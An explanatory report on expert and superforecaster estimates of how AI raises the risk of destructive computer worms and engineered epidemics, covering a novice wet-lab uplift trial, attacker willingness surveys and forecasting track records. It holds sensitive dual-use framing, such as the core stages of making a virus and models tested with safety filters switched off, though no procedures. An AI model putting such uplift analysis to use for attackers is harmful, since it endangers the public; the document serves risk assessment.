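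The researchers invited 33 people, partly because they were easy to reach, and paid them an average of about $700 each. The first survey, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents: 8 cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters, who are generalists with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 13 superforecasters but only 4 experts. Respondents read a 16-page summary of the research that left out the researchers' own estimates, and they had no chance to discuss their answers.

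When respondents assumed that hackers had the ability described in the test result, their median probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total damage from such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Halstead and Righetti's risk model, which counts only the first major worm of the year, gave a smaller increase of about $1 billion to $10 billion.

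The researchers, the median expert and the median superforecaster broadly agreed on the size of the risk. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the risk model used Halstead and Righetti's own damage figures for everyone, so the groups' results could differ only in the probability of an attack, which can't exceed 100%. All the respondents had also read the same summary, and some of the experts had commented on drafts of the report.

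They disagreed much more about the parts, especially the skill of mid-level attackers and whether states would want to launch a worm. The second survey asked for the chance that at least one attacker of each type would be willing to launch a destructive worm within a year if able to:

| Type of attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 99% | 90% | 99% |
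| Professional working alone | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State team of 100 | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| State team of 1,000 | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The high figures for individuals have some historical support. Between 1998 and 2005, hobbyists and lone professionals launched four to nine intentionally destructive worms. Worms were much easier to write then. ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million systems in 2000, took one person an estimated two weeks of work. Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry and NotPetya each took at least a year of work by someone with state-level skills. Email filters and automatic updates have also made worms harder to spread, so the recent lack of worms from individuals probably reflects a lack of ability, not of willingness.

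The estimates of 4% and 90% could partly reflect different ideas of who belongs to this class of attacker, which can include both criminal gangs and terrorist organisations. Criminal gangs have more to lose. The Ukrainian group behind Conficker, which infected about 10 million systems in 2008, never used it for a major attack because it had attracted too much attention. Terrorist organisations may care less about being caught.

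The way the risk model combines willingness with ability may also understate the risk from individuals. Suppose a quarter of lone professionals can launch a worm, and there is an 85% chance that at least one person in the class is willing. The model multiplies these figures to get a 21% chance of an attack, as if either everyone in the class had the ability or no one did. But Halstead and Righetti's respondents estimated that the class contains 10,000 to 100,000 people, so thousands of them would be able to launch a worm. If willingness is spread at random across the class, the chance that at least one person is both able and willing is about 38%.

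### What would settle the disagreements

Experts sometimes seem to disagree only because they read the question in different ways. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, SaferAI's modellers report that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently. Analysts can find many of these differences by asking experts to explain the question in their own words before they answer. Resolving the remaining disagreements requires evidence about the test, the attackers or the defences.

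The pilot's main disagreement was about the test, and a fairly small experiment could help resolve it. Researchers could recruit people about as skilled as a typical criminal group, give them a model that can solve the hardest Cybench task, and have them attack a realistic simulated company. In 30 independent attempts, group A's estimate of 72% implies about 22 successes, and group B's 38% implies about 11. If one estimate were correct, chance would rarely produce the result implied by the other. A comparison group without AI would also test the assumed baseline success rate of about a quarter. However, volunteers don't face the same pressures as criminals, and the result would apply only to companies with similar defences.

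The doubt about negotiation needs a different test, such as a simulated ransom negotiation with and without AI. Real payment rates are harder to interpret because they also depend on victims' insurance, backups and legal advice.

The number of attackers and attempts depends on how criminals behave, and incident data can help estimate it. In the estimates from SaferAI's simulated specialists, attempts per attacker were never the largest source of added risk, partly because the specialists expected fear of the police and a lack of equipment to hold criminals back. By contrast, the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks reported by the NCSC fits the view that AI lets criminals attack more often, but the report doesn't show whether existing groups attacked more often or new ones appeared. To find out, investigators would need to track attacks by group and include failed attempts, perhaps by using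 decoy computers that record every attack on them.

The rise also doesn't settle the dispute between groups A and B. The attackers benefited mainly from speed and low cost, whereas the hardest Cybench tasks measure technical skill. A model's price and reliability on easy tasks might have predicted this rise better.

Halstead and Righetti think that the most capable states could probably have launched a destructive worm throughout 1998 to 2023, but they count only one case, NotPetya. If the annual chance of a state launching one had been 35%, as the median expert estimated, the probability of seeing one attack or none in those 26 years would have been only about 0.02%. The 35% estimate looks much too high unless the experts were counting smaller worms that the historical data leave out, or think that states have become more aggressive. The historical record can't distinguish between 3% and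 5%, and several more years without an attack wouldn't change that.

Other disagreements are about defences. The ransomware specialists who expected AI to give little help once an attacker is inside a network argued that success at that stage depends mostly on how the victim has set up its security. Others replied that most small companies have poor security, and that a faster attacker has a better chance of finishing before anyone notices. Researchers could test this by running the same AI model against networks that differ only in their defences, such as whether security staff are on duty.

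The worm survey also covered two ways to reduce the risk: keeping the AI model behind safeguards, and giving trusted defenders access four months before everyone else. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both would help, but respondents disagreed about how much. They noted that safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers. That could still be valuable because, according to the willingness table, individual attackers are the most likely to launch a worm if they can.

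Whether four months is long enough depends on how quickly defenders find flaws and how quickly everyone else installs the patches. Software makers could measure both by giving defenders early access to a new model and recording how many of the flaws they find are still unpatched on customers' machines four months later.

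## What biology specialists inferred, and a laboratory trial that checked them

Biology already has the kind of experiment that could settle the dispute over Cybench. In the summer of 2025, researchers let people with almost no laboratory experience use AI models that had outscored virologists on a written test, then measured what these people could do in a laboratory. Specialists had already estimated how much such a test score should raise the risk of an epidemic. Another panel predicted the trial's outcome before the results came in, so we can compare expert estimates of uplift with a measurement.

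### A fivefold rise in risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The institute asked them for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how that chance would change if evaluators found, in early 2026, that AI had one of 13 capabilities. The specialists' median answers included:

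| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The median specialist thought that a result on a written test should raise the annual risk fivefold, from 0.3% (about one such epidemic every 330 years) to 1.5% (about one every 67 years).

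The test result raised the median risk slightly more than the influenza assumption did, which is odd. A model could do very well on a written test without enabling half of non-experts to make a virus, so the influenza assumption should have raised it more. Medians from 46 people are imprecise, and some specialists may have taken a high score as a sign that AI had other dangerous abilities. Even so, the specialists seem to have treated a high score as at least as worrying as the ability it is supposed to indicate.

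The superforecasters gave similar medians, but forecasters within each group disagreed widely. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) used the survey's answers to a narrower question, the chance that a person who tries to make a virus succeeds. Both groups' answers to that question spanned several orders of magnitude. With a spread that wide, similar medians don't necessarily mean that the two groups agreed.

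The panel may also be unrepresentative. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, an essay criticising the survey, notes that the institute invited about 1,500 specialists and only 46 (3%) finished. The institute had told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. As with the Delphi panel on AI risks, those who took part are probably more worried than their colleagues. That could inflate the 1.5% as well as the 0.3%, since people who worry about AI probably also expect a test result to matter more. The participants were well qualified, though, as 78% had a doctorate and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

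### What the virology test measures

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent AI model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and the person or model has to pick out all the true ones and no others. Guessing therefore rarely succeeds, working about one time in 16 with four statements and about one time in 1,000 with ten.

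In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The experts who set the human benchmark had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

This result is impressive because such troubleshooting knowledge usually comes from years of experience. But the test gives the model a clear description of the problem, often with a picture. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, and then carry out the advice by hand.

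Published scores are not always comparable either. The version of the test used for Beam has 279 questions, but Beam's scores cover only the 107 that don't need images. Beam's makers warn against treating these scores as results for the whole test.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the survey's full paper, reports that AI had already crossed the test threshold, which most respondents had not expected until after 2030. o3 crossed it in April 2025. That makes the specialists' estimate for 2028, taken literally, 1.5% rather than 0.3%.

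### The disagreement over hands-on skill

Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that is hard to write down, such as how to handle delicate samples or recognise by eye when cells are unhealthy. If making a virus depends mostly on tacit knowledge, a model that gives excellent written advice may help a beginner very little.

The specialists Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to recreate a known virus outside their own speciality. Others thought most novices could succeed with online resources and courses. The sceptics pointed out that new students take months to carry out such work even under supervision. Their opponents replied that many of the standard examples date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that methods have since become simpler.

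Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose researchers helped to create the virology test. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think that misuse may require only the basic skills. As evidence that these skills are common, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science that American universities awarded in 2022. However, those graduates had teachers, equipment and several years to learn.

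The dispute matters because novices far outnumber specialists. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people in the world have both a doctorate in laboratory biology and enough money to attempt an attack alone, and that about 20% of them, or 30,000 people, could make a virus. About 20 million people with science degrees have enough money, but only about 1% of them could make one. If AI raised that share to 11%, another two million people could make a virus. Very few people in either group would ever want to make one, but the estimate of risk depends heavily on whether AI can supply what the novices lack.

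Righetti's risk model multiplies the number of such people by their chance of success in the laboratory, their chance of overcoming practical obstacles, the share who would try, and the chance that an attack starts an epidemic. To get expected deaths, he multiplies the result by the number an epidemic would kill. He assumes that AI raises science graduates' success by ten percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, though the 90% interval for the second figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

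Righetti expected AI to multiply the risk by about seven, and the survey's specialists expected about five. The estimates are similar partly because Righetti used the survey's answers as evidence. But he made his increase depend on a trial in which people work in a laboratory, whereas the specialists' increase followed from a written test.

### The Active Site trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest trial of this kind so far in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Righetti was one of the paper's senior authors. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

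The AI group could use all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, with their safety filters switched off. Participants worked in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Together, these tasks represent the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

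Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few successes, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

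The results for single tasks are slightly more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues used a statistical model to combine the evidence from all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied success on the core tasks by 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35) and success on a typical task of this sort by 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62).

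These estimates use more of the data, but Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. A modest benefit is most plausible. A very large one is unlikely, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models.

The results give some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although experts had expected this task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. The other two core tasks were much harder than expected.

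The trial was easier than real misuse in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and the tasks were separate and partly simplified. But they had only eight weeks of half-days, could not study at home and received just four hours of training in using AI. A determined person might persist for a year. Hong and colleagues therefore advise against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

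The trial also allows a rough check on Righetti's condition that AI raise science graduates' success by ten percentage points. The observed difference was −1.4 points, with a standard 95% interval of about −10 to +7. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably fell short of Righetti's condition, even though the trial's tasks were simpler than making influenza virus. But o3, one of those models, had already met the survey's condition on the virology test. An official relying on the test would have raised the estimated risk fivefold, while one relying on the trial would have left it roughly unchanged.

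### What the forecasters got wrong

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's results: 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the median forecasts for the share of people who would complete all three core tasks, with the difference and ratio that they imply:

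| | Internet only | With AI | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 | 1.33 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

Every median was too high, but some of the errors could be due to chance in the trial. Five of the 76 people without AI succeeded, so the true success rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. The overall forecast of 12% and the superforecasters' 8% are inside that range, while the virologists' 30% is far above it. The forecasters' clearest mistake was on the AI group, where the range is about 2% to 13% and all three medians are above it.

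The predicted ratios look more accurate than the predicted success rates. The overall medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial does not rule out that AI roughly doubles a novice's chance of success. The virologists were furthest off on the success rates, but their medians imply a ratio of 1.33, almost the same as the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated afterwards for the core tasks.

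That does not show that the virologists understood AI's effect best, because there were only 17 of them and the estimate of 1.32 is very uncertain. A ratio of two medians can also differ from the typical forecaster's own ratio. Suppose three people forecast success rates of 5%, 10% and 30% without AI, and 20%, 15% and 30%, respectively, with it. The medians are 10% and 20%, a ratio of 2, but the three people's own ratios are 4, 1.5 and 1, which have a median of 1.5. The same problem affects the differences in the table.

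The forecasts were less accurate as differences in percentage points than as ratios. The implied gains of 15, 10 and 8 points are all above the trial's upper limit of about 7, though the superforecasters' gain is only just above it. The forecasters assumed too high a success rate without AI, and a bad baseline distorts absolute differences more than ratios, as in the earlier ransomware example.

An analyst could have reduced this error by measuring the baseline first. If the forecasters had known that 6.6% would succeed without AI and had applied their ratio of 2.25, they would have predicted about 15% with AI instead of 27%. That is still too high, but the error is less than half as large. But a small pilot can give an inaccurate baseline. Hong and colleagues had consulted experts and run pilot tests, yet the success rates they planned for were further off than the median forecaster's.

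The superforecasters appear to have done best, but the evidence for differences between the groups is weak. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the virologists and everyone else, or between the superforecasters and the experts. The difference closest to significance was in the forecasts for the AI group, where the virologists' median was 40% and everyone else's was 20% (p = 0.065). When they resampled the forecasters many times, the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples. They regard this order as robust, but up to a quarter of the samples may have had a different one.

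The superforecasters' advantage is clearer in a ranking based on all 12 questions that could be checked against the trial. They made up 10 of the 15 most accurate forecasters, and the other five were biosecurity experts. If accuracy were unrelated to group, at least ten superforecasters would reach the top 15 only about 2% of the time. But all 12 questions concerned the same trial, in which novices did worse than most people expected. Anyone who tends to give low numbers would have done well on many of the questions for that reason alone. The superforecasters' advantage might disappear in a trial where novices did better than expected.

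### What the result did to estimates of risk

Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or an attack, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

This median is the same as the baseline in the institute's earlier survey, even though o3 had met that survey's condition on the virology test months earlier. If the new panel had reasoned as the earlier specialists said they would, its median should have been closer to 1.5%. The two panels may have included different people, some of the new panel may not have heard about o3's score, and a median is imprecise when answers vary so much. Still, the result suggests that people may raise their estimates less when a test result arrives than they say they would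 when it is hypothetical.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results of the trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the 15 most accurate forecasters it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

A small change in the forecasts is reasonable because the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, it tested models that would be years out of date by 2028, and much of the risk doesn't involve novices. The forecasts also moved closer together, which Parry and colleagues attribute both to the trial and to the forecasters' knowledge of each other's predictions. As in a Delphi study, some of the increased agreement may therefore reflect other people's opinions rather than the evidence.

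The forecasters then considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, their median risk estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%.

A simple formula nearly reproduces these medians:

risk = 0.2% + 0.02 × share of novices who succeed with AI

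For success rates of 5%, 25% and 50%, this gives risks of 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%. Under this formula, two-thirds of the risk at the lowest success rate does not depend on novices and could come from laboratory accidents, states or trained biologists. This would explain why a fivefold increase in novices' success only about doubles the total risk. The formula fits group medians, so individual forecasters may not reason this way, but it gives a developer a rough way to estimate risk from a trial result.

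The 1.3% is also close to the 1.25% that specialists in the earlier survey estimated for a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The tasks are not identical, and we don't know whether either figure is right, but the two panels agreed fairly well about what a real laboratory ability would mean for the risk. The earlier inference, from a high score on a written test to that ability, looks doubtful.

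### Large gains on a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when novices answered questions instead of doing experiments. The study used eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 with scientific training and programming experience did longer tasks, with or without AI. The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken.

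The comparison with experts is somewhat unfair because the experts had at most half an hour per question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. There were also few participants, but the gain over the internet alone is too large to dismiss.

The models in this study came from the same generation as those in the Active Site trial, and both groups of novices could use o3, so better models can't explain why the effect was about 4 on a computer but about 1.4 for a typical laboratory task. The two intervals barely avoid overlapping, with the laboratory one ending at 2.62 and the computer one beginning at 2.63. Because the studies measured different outcomes in different people, the gap between their results is only a rough indication of how far a written test overstates practical help.

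Part of the explanation is that the computer tasks resemble the tests on which the models already do well. A novice who copied a model's answers would score as well as the model. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so some participants apparently rejected good answers or made them worse. In a laboratory, a person has no answer to copy and has to act on the advice, see what happens and ask again.

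Hong and colleagues suggest two further reasons. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong reply. Participants may also have used the models poorly: 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. However, people who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

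### Wrong advice and newer models

A later analysis suggests that the models' mistakes also mattered. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on a part of the DNA task that participants could do entirely at a computer, which was choosing the right components and method. A good model should help most with this part because it requires no manual skill.

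In their last attempt at the DNA task, 27 of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials used the wrong components, and another four used the right ones with the wrong method. Only the remaining 29 had a chance of succeeding, and 12 of them did, so the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41%. Clumsy laboratory work had looked like the main obstacle because the original records listed 56 people as having ordered the right materials, which would make the success rate only 21%. But many participants had ordered several components, only some of which were right.

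If the other 31 had received correct advice and done equally well, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That is probably an overestimate, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Most would still have had to complete the virus task. But the recount weakens the argument that lack of manual skill alone held the novices back. It also fits the trial's finding that the AI group did worse than the internet group at only one of the 22 steps, the final step of the DNA task.

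Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. This prediction infers how people will perform from improvements in models' answers, which is the same kind of inference that failed in 2025. But it is more specific than a prediction from a test score, because the researchers know which advice misled participants and can check whether a new model gets it right.

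After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected little change. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ranged only from 6% to 7.5%. This agreement suggests that most forecasters started from the last result and added a little. They had overestimated AI once and may now be underestimating it, since they answered before the analysis of the transcripts came out. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work. Unless far more novices succeed than in 2025, such a trial would need easier tasks, more time or many more than 153 participants to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of the success rate.

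## How well people have forecast AI progress

The biology and worm surveys asked people how much an AI ability would raise the risk and when AI would have that ability. There is now a fair amount of evidence on how well people forecast the timing of AI progress, but very little on how well they forecast the risk.

Forecasts about AI fall into three kinds. Benchmark forecasts predict a test score, such as the share of a set of maths problems that the best model will solve by December. Capability forecasts predict when AI will be able to do something, such as match a team of virologists. Forecasts of effects predict real-world outcomes, such as job losses, company revenue or deaths in an epidemic.

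### Benchmark scores

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared experts with superforecasters. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked alone at first, then in teams whose members tried to persuade one another. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four AI results surprised both groups. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

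| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Language models improved faster than expected in general, which probably raised all four results. Someone who misjudged that trend would have done badly on every question, so the table shows something closer to one large error than four separate ones. Treating the results as independent would give about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening under the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 under the experts', making the evidence that the experts understood AI better look much stronger than it is.

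Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but did not beat two simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or extend the current trend. The rules did well because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Expecting little change therefore works well on most questions, but it made forecasts of AI benchmarks less accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

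Later forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but it solved 94% by September. He had also predicted that AI would reach 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year before that. Both of his forecasts were higher than those of most of the panel. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less.

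Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread low scores. Suppose a score doubles every six months and has just risen from 2% to 4%. Someone who expects two more points every six months will predict 10% after 18 months, but doubling gives 32%.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon quickly became outdated. The time horizon is how long a human expert needs for the software tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR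 reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos. If the model already had this ability when the survey opened, some of the error may have come from misjudging existing capabilities rather than future progress.

The experts also seem to have expected a slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert gave 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, so superforecasters were not always the more cautious group. (Medians from separate questions need not describe any one person's views.)

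At least one prominent forecast overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating all coding and then becoming far more capable than people within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

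### Dates of capabilities

AI researchers' earlier forecasts were more accurate than the recent record suggests. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked them when 32 narrow tasks, from writing Python code to folding laundry, would become feasible. Levermore (2023) checked the answers six and a half years later and judged that ten of the tasks had become feasible, while the researchers' median forecasts implied about nine.

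The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, where lower is better and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Moving all their predicted dates substantially earlier or later would have made the score worse. Giving every task a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, but 31% was the share of tasks that became feasible, which they could not have known in advance. The researchers predicted the overall pace better than they predicted which tasks would come first. Four of the eight tasks they had given at least a 50% chance had become feasible, as had six of the other 24. AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

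The best-known forecasts are about when AI will outperform people at everything. For the largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. That date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, so it moved 13 years earlier in a single year after moving only one year earlier in the previous six.

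These dates depend heavily on the question. When Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the gap of about 70 years between the task and occupation dates is hard to justify. Respondents to the occupation question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, though both questions asked only about feasibility.

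A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the researchers gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34, a larger difference than the 13-year shift between the surveys. Nobody knows which wording is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight. Levermore compared the two wordings for ten of the narrow tasks in the 2016 survey and found a less consistent effect. Asking about fixed periods gave later forecasts for five tasks, earlier ones for two and the same for three.

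Forecasts were most clearly wrong about mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers thought it would take 27 years for AI to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, which Todd cites, the median date was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

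Nobody can yet score the forecasts for general human-level AI. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060 and the median expert in 2046, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. About 33 superforecasters and 24 experts answered, and only nine of the experts specialised in AI. In the 2026 LEAP survey, a panel forecast when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median forecast was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts.

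The panel's dates are conditional on such AI arriving before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so combining the two medians gives about a 40% chance by 2050 rather than 50%. The dates are also for when most panellists would agree that such AI exists, which could be some time after it does. The institute had already revised its first LEAP report after critics found an error in how it treated another question about what the panel would later conclude.

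Differences in definition don't explain all the disagreement. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and have the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They also note that too few forecasts have resolved to show who is well calibrated.

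Todd thinks company leaders have been slightly too optimistic, and that someone would have done well to assume that whatever they predicted within six months would take six to 18 months. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had marked only one of five settled predictions as correct, which was for a gold medal at the mathematics Olympiad. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and it counts a miss of a few months the same as a miss of decades.

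### Two thresholds for misuse

The biology survey also asked participants when AI would reach each capability, and most expected this to happen between 2030 and 2040. But o3 had matched the best of five teams of virologists on the virology test by April 2025, before the Forecasting Research Institute published the survey. AI had probably also reached a second threshold, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

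A participant who wrongly thinks a test result is at least five years away may not consider its consequences as carefully as one who expects it next month. An organisation that makes the same mistake might also put off preparing safeguards.

The worm panel seems to have made a similar mistake in forecasting when AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit, which was the panel's threshold. The median expert expected this in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti collected these forecasts when models were good at finding flaws but poor at writing code to exploit them. Models became much better at writing exploits in 2026 with Claude Mythos, and the researchers now call both dates conservative.

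This is probably a miss, but it hasn't been confirmed. When Halstead and Righetti wrote their report, nobody had released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards, so they didn't think AI had met the threshold. The threshold also concerns what people can do with a model, so checking it properly would require an experiment with hackers, whereas for the virology test, evaluators only had to give o3 the questions.

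### Effects on the world

The few resolved forecasts about AI's effects mostly concern how much people use it. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may be too high.

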